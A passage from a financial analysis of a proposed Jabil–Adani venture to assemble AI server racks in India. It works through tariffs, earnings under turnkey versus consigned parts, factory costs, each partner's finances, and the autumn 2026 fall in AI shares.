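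Assembling a rack in India may not make it Indian for tariff purposes. American customs officers treat a product as coming from the country where it was last substantially changed, and bolting finished trays into a cabinet may not count as a substantial change. A rack built from Taiwanese trays could therefore face the tariff on Taiwan. Tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper, which the Supreme Court ruling left in place, are a more immediate problem for transformers and metal cabinets. The United States is short of large transformers, but it is a risky first export market for an Indian factory.

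### A worked example of earnings

If the venture sold $10 billion of racks a year on turnkey terms at a 6% operating margin, it would earn $600 million before interest and tax, or $300 million for each partner. At $3 million a rack, those sales would require about 3,300 racks, or two-thirds of a gigawatt of capacity.

If customers consigned parts worth 80% of that revenue, the factory would build the same racks with the same people, but its revenue would fall to $2 billion. If its profit stayed at $600 million, its margin would rise to 30%. If customers paid only enough for a 6% margin on the smaller revenue, its profit would fall to $120 million.

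| | Turnkey | Consigned, same profit | Consigned, same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks built | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Revenue | $10 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Operating profit | $600 million | $600 million | $120 million |
| Operating margin | 6% | 30% | 6% |
| Cost of holding the costly parts | $105 million | None | None |
| Profit after that cost | $495 million | $600 million | $120 million |
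| Each partner's half, before other interest and tax | $248 million | $300 million | $60 million |

The cost of holding stock is calculated for a venture that keeps 60 days' supply of the $8 billion of parts, worth about $1.3 billion, and finances it at 8% a year. Supplier credit and customer deposits would reduce this cost, while late customer payments would increase it. If foreign suppliers kept half the stock in a bonded warehouse until the venture needed it, the venture would save about $53 million a year.

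Profit under consignment would probably be closer to $120 million than to $600 million. A profit of $600 million would be $180,000 a rack, and a hyperscaler that can buy processors itself has no reason to pay that much for assembly and testing. A 6% margin may also be optimistic for turnkey racks, because customers know what the processors cost and resist a large markup on them. At 3%, the turnkey factory would earn $300 million, or $195 million after the cost of holding stock.

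Margins are therefore of little use unless the company also discloses who buys the parts. Return on capital is a better measure. If the factory cost $400 million, the turnkey version would tie up about $1.7 billion in buildings, machines and stock, and its $600 million profit would be a 35% return. The consigned version would tie up only the $400 million, and its $120 million profit would be a 30% return. The returns are similar even though the turnkey profit is five times as large, and the consigned factory carries much less risk of being left with outdated chips.

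Tax would reduce these sums further. On turnkey terms, each partner's half would be about $185 million after stock costs and Indian company tax. If the venture paid all of that out as dividends, Jabil would receive about $157 million, because India normally withholds 15% of a dividend to an American parent under its tax treaty with the United States.

Sales in rupees would add another risk, because the parts are priced in dollars. If the rupee fell 3% between the quotation and the customer's payment, the $8 billion of parts would cost the equivalent of $240 million more, or 40% of the $600 million profit. The venture could quote in dollars or buy protection against currency losses from a bank, and its contracts with Indian customers would have to specify who pays for that protection.

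### Jabil's margin as a yardstick

Jabil's results suggest that the 6% in the example is a little optimistic. Jabil (2026) reported core operating income of $504 million on revenue of $8.8 billion for the quarter that ended in May 2026, a core operating margin of about 5.7%. This measure, which is Jabil's own, excludes restructuring, share-based pay and the amortisation of intangible assets, such as the customer relationships it acquired with Hanley. According to Baystreet.ca, Jabil's operating income for all of fiscal 2026 under standard American accounting was $1.7 billion on revenue of $36.0 billion, a margin of about 4.7%.

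Neither figure is a good forecast for the venture, since Jabil's average combines turnkey and consigned work with medical devices, car electronics and many other products. The average could rise because Jabil became more efficient, or only because more customers supplied their own parts.

### What the factory would cost

Jabil usually spends 1.5% to 2% of its revenue on plant and equipment. In the example, that would be $150 million to $200 million a year on turnkey terms but only $30 million to $40 million with consigned parts, although the factory would need the same machines. The ratio is also an average across about a hundred sites, most of which already have buildings, power supplies and production lines. A new factory has to buy all of these before it has any revenue.

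In June 2025, Jabil said it would invest about $500 million over several years in the American Southeast to serve AI and cloud customers. The programme includes the North Carolina plant, which Dastoor expects to reach $3 billion of sales in its third year. If the plant took most of the money, the investment would be about 17% of those sales, roughly ten times Jabil's normal yearly ratio of investment to sales. Construction costs less in India, but imported test and cooling equipment would cost much the same. The $400 million in the example is a guess based on this comparison, and board lines or a transformer plant would add to it.

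A slow start could remove almost all the first year's profit. Writing off $400 million over eight years costs $50 million a year, whatever the factory makes. In the consigned example with a 6% margin, the factory earns $170 million before that charge and $120 million after it. If it reached only a third of its planned output in the first year, as Jabil expects in North Carolina, and its other costs fell in proportion, it would earn $57 million before the charge and $7 million after it. Its other costs would probably fall by less, because it would have to hire and train people early. The partners should therefore expect a loss in the first year, and Dastoor's "meaningful contributions" in fiscal 2028 are more likely to be revenue than profit.

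### What each partner can afford

Jabil could easily pay $200 million for its half of such a factory. It generated more than $1.3 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2025, by its own adjusted measure, and it paid over $700 million for Hanley. Its usual ratio implies capital spending of $670 million to $890 million in fiscal 2027. The $200 million would be 22% to 30% of that, and the partners would spread it over about two years.

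Paying for half the turnkey stock would be harder. That would take another $660 million. Jabil had $1.4 billion of cash at the end of May 2026, but it needs much of that for its own growing business. In recent years it has also aimed to spend about 80% of its free cash flow on share buybacks, which would leave about $260 million a year at the 2025 level. Jabil could borrow or buy back fewer shares, but investors who value its low capital needs might object to either.

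Adani Enterprises has larger investment plans but weaker current earnings. It planned to invest about 360 billion rupees in the year to March 2026, so $200 million (about 19 billion rupees) would be about 5% of that year's total. But it borrows heavily to pay for its projects and owed around $10 billion, including leases, in March 2025. It also raised about 249 billion rupees from shareholders at the end of 2025. The venture would have to compete for money with airports, roads, a copper smelter, a petrochemical plant and the data centres themselves.

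The net loss of 11.6 billion rupees for April to June 2026 is a concern, but it may overstate the weakness of the underlying business. The $275 million Iran settlement (about 27 billion rupees) is more than twice the loss and would account for it if Adani charged the whole sum to that quarter. The billion-dollar sale of airport shares helps the parent company only indirectly. The airport subsidiary issued new shares, so it receives the money and needs less from its parent.

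Both companies can therefore afford a factory that works mainly with consigned parts. A multi-gigawatt turnkey business would need bank loans, large customer deposits or an outside investor. Lenders would probably want firm orders first, and perhaps guarantees from both parents. Such guarantees would return to Adani and Jabil much of the risk that a separate company is supposed to contain. If the partners announce a large investment, the split between buildings and working capital will be more informative than the total.

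### The autumn fall in AI shares

Shares tied to AI fell in the autumn of 2026, and Jabil's had dropped before the October memorandum. StockStory reported them at $289.21 on 1 October, down 9% from $319.09 just before its results, even though Jabil's revenue and profit had beaten forecasts. Adani Enterprises was in a stronger position when it signed, since its shares had risen 26.59% in six months, according to Moneycontrol Hindi (2026).

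A lower share price would make buybacks a more attractive use of Jabil's money, though it would take no cash out of either company. Jabil forecasts adjusted earnings of $17.55 a share for fiscal 2027, so each dollar it spent on its own shares at $289.21 would buy about 6 cents of yearly earnings. If the price fell by a quarter, the same dollar would buy about 8 cents. A factory in India that might lose money at first would then be harder to justify, because it has to look like a better investment than buybacks. For Adani, weaker markets would mainly make it more expensive to sell new shares in itself or its subsidiaries.

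The larger effect would come through customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft pay for much of their data centre spending from existing profits and can keep spending through a few bad months. Young AI cloud companies depend on investors and lenders, and would probably cut or delay orders first. They are also the customers most likely to need turnkey racks, so the fall strengthens the case for starting with hyperscalers that supply their own processors. The fall might also ease supply a little if cancelled orders elsewhere freed up chips and memory.

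So far, the fall in share prices is more a reason for the partners to build in stages than to withdraw. Large cloud companies normally update their spending plans when they report results in late January and early February. A cut of a fifth or more to their 2027 plans would matter much more to the venture than another bad week for shares, because Jabil's American and Mexican factories would then have room for orders that might otherwise have gone to India.
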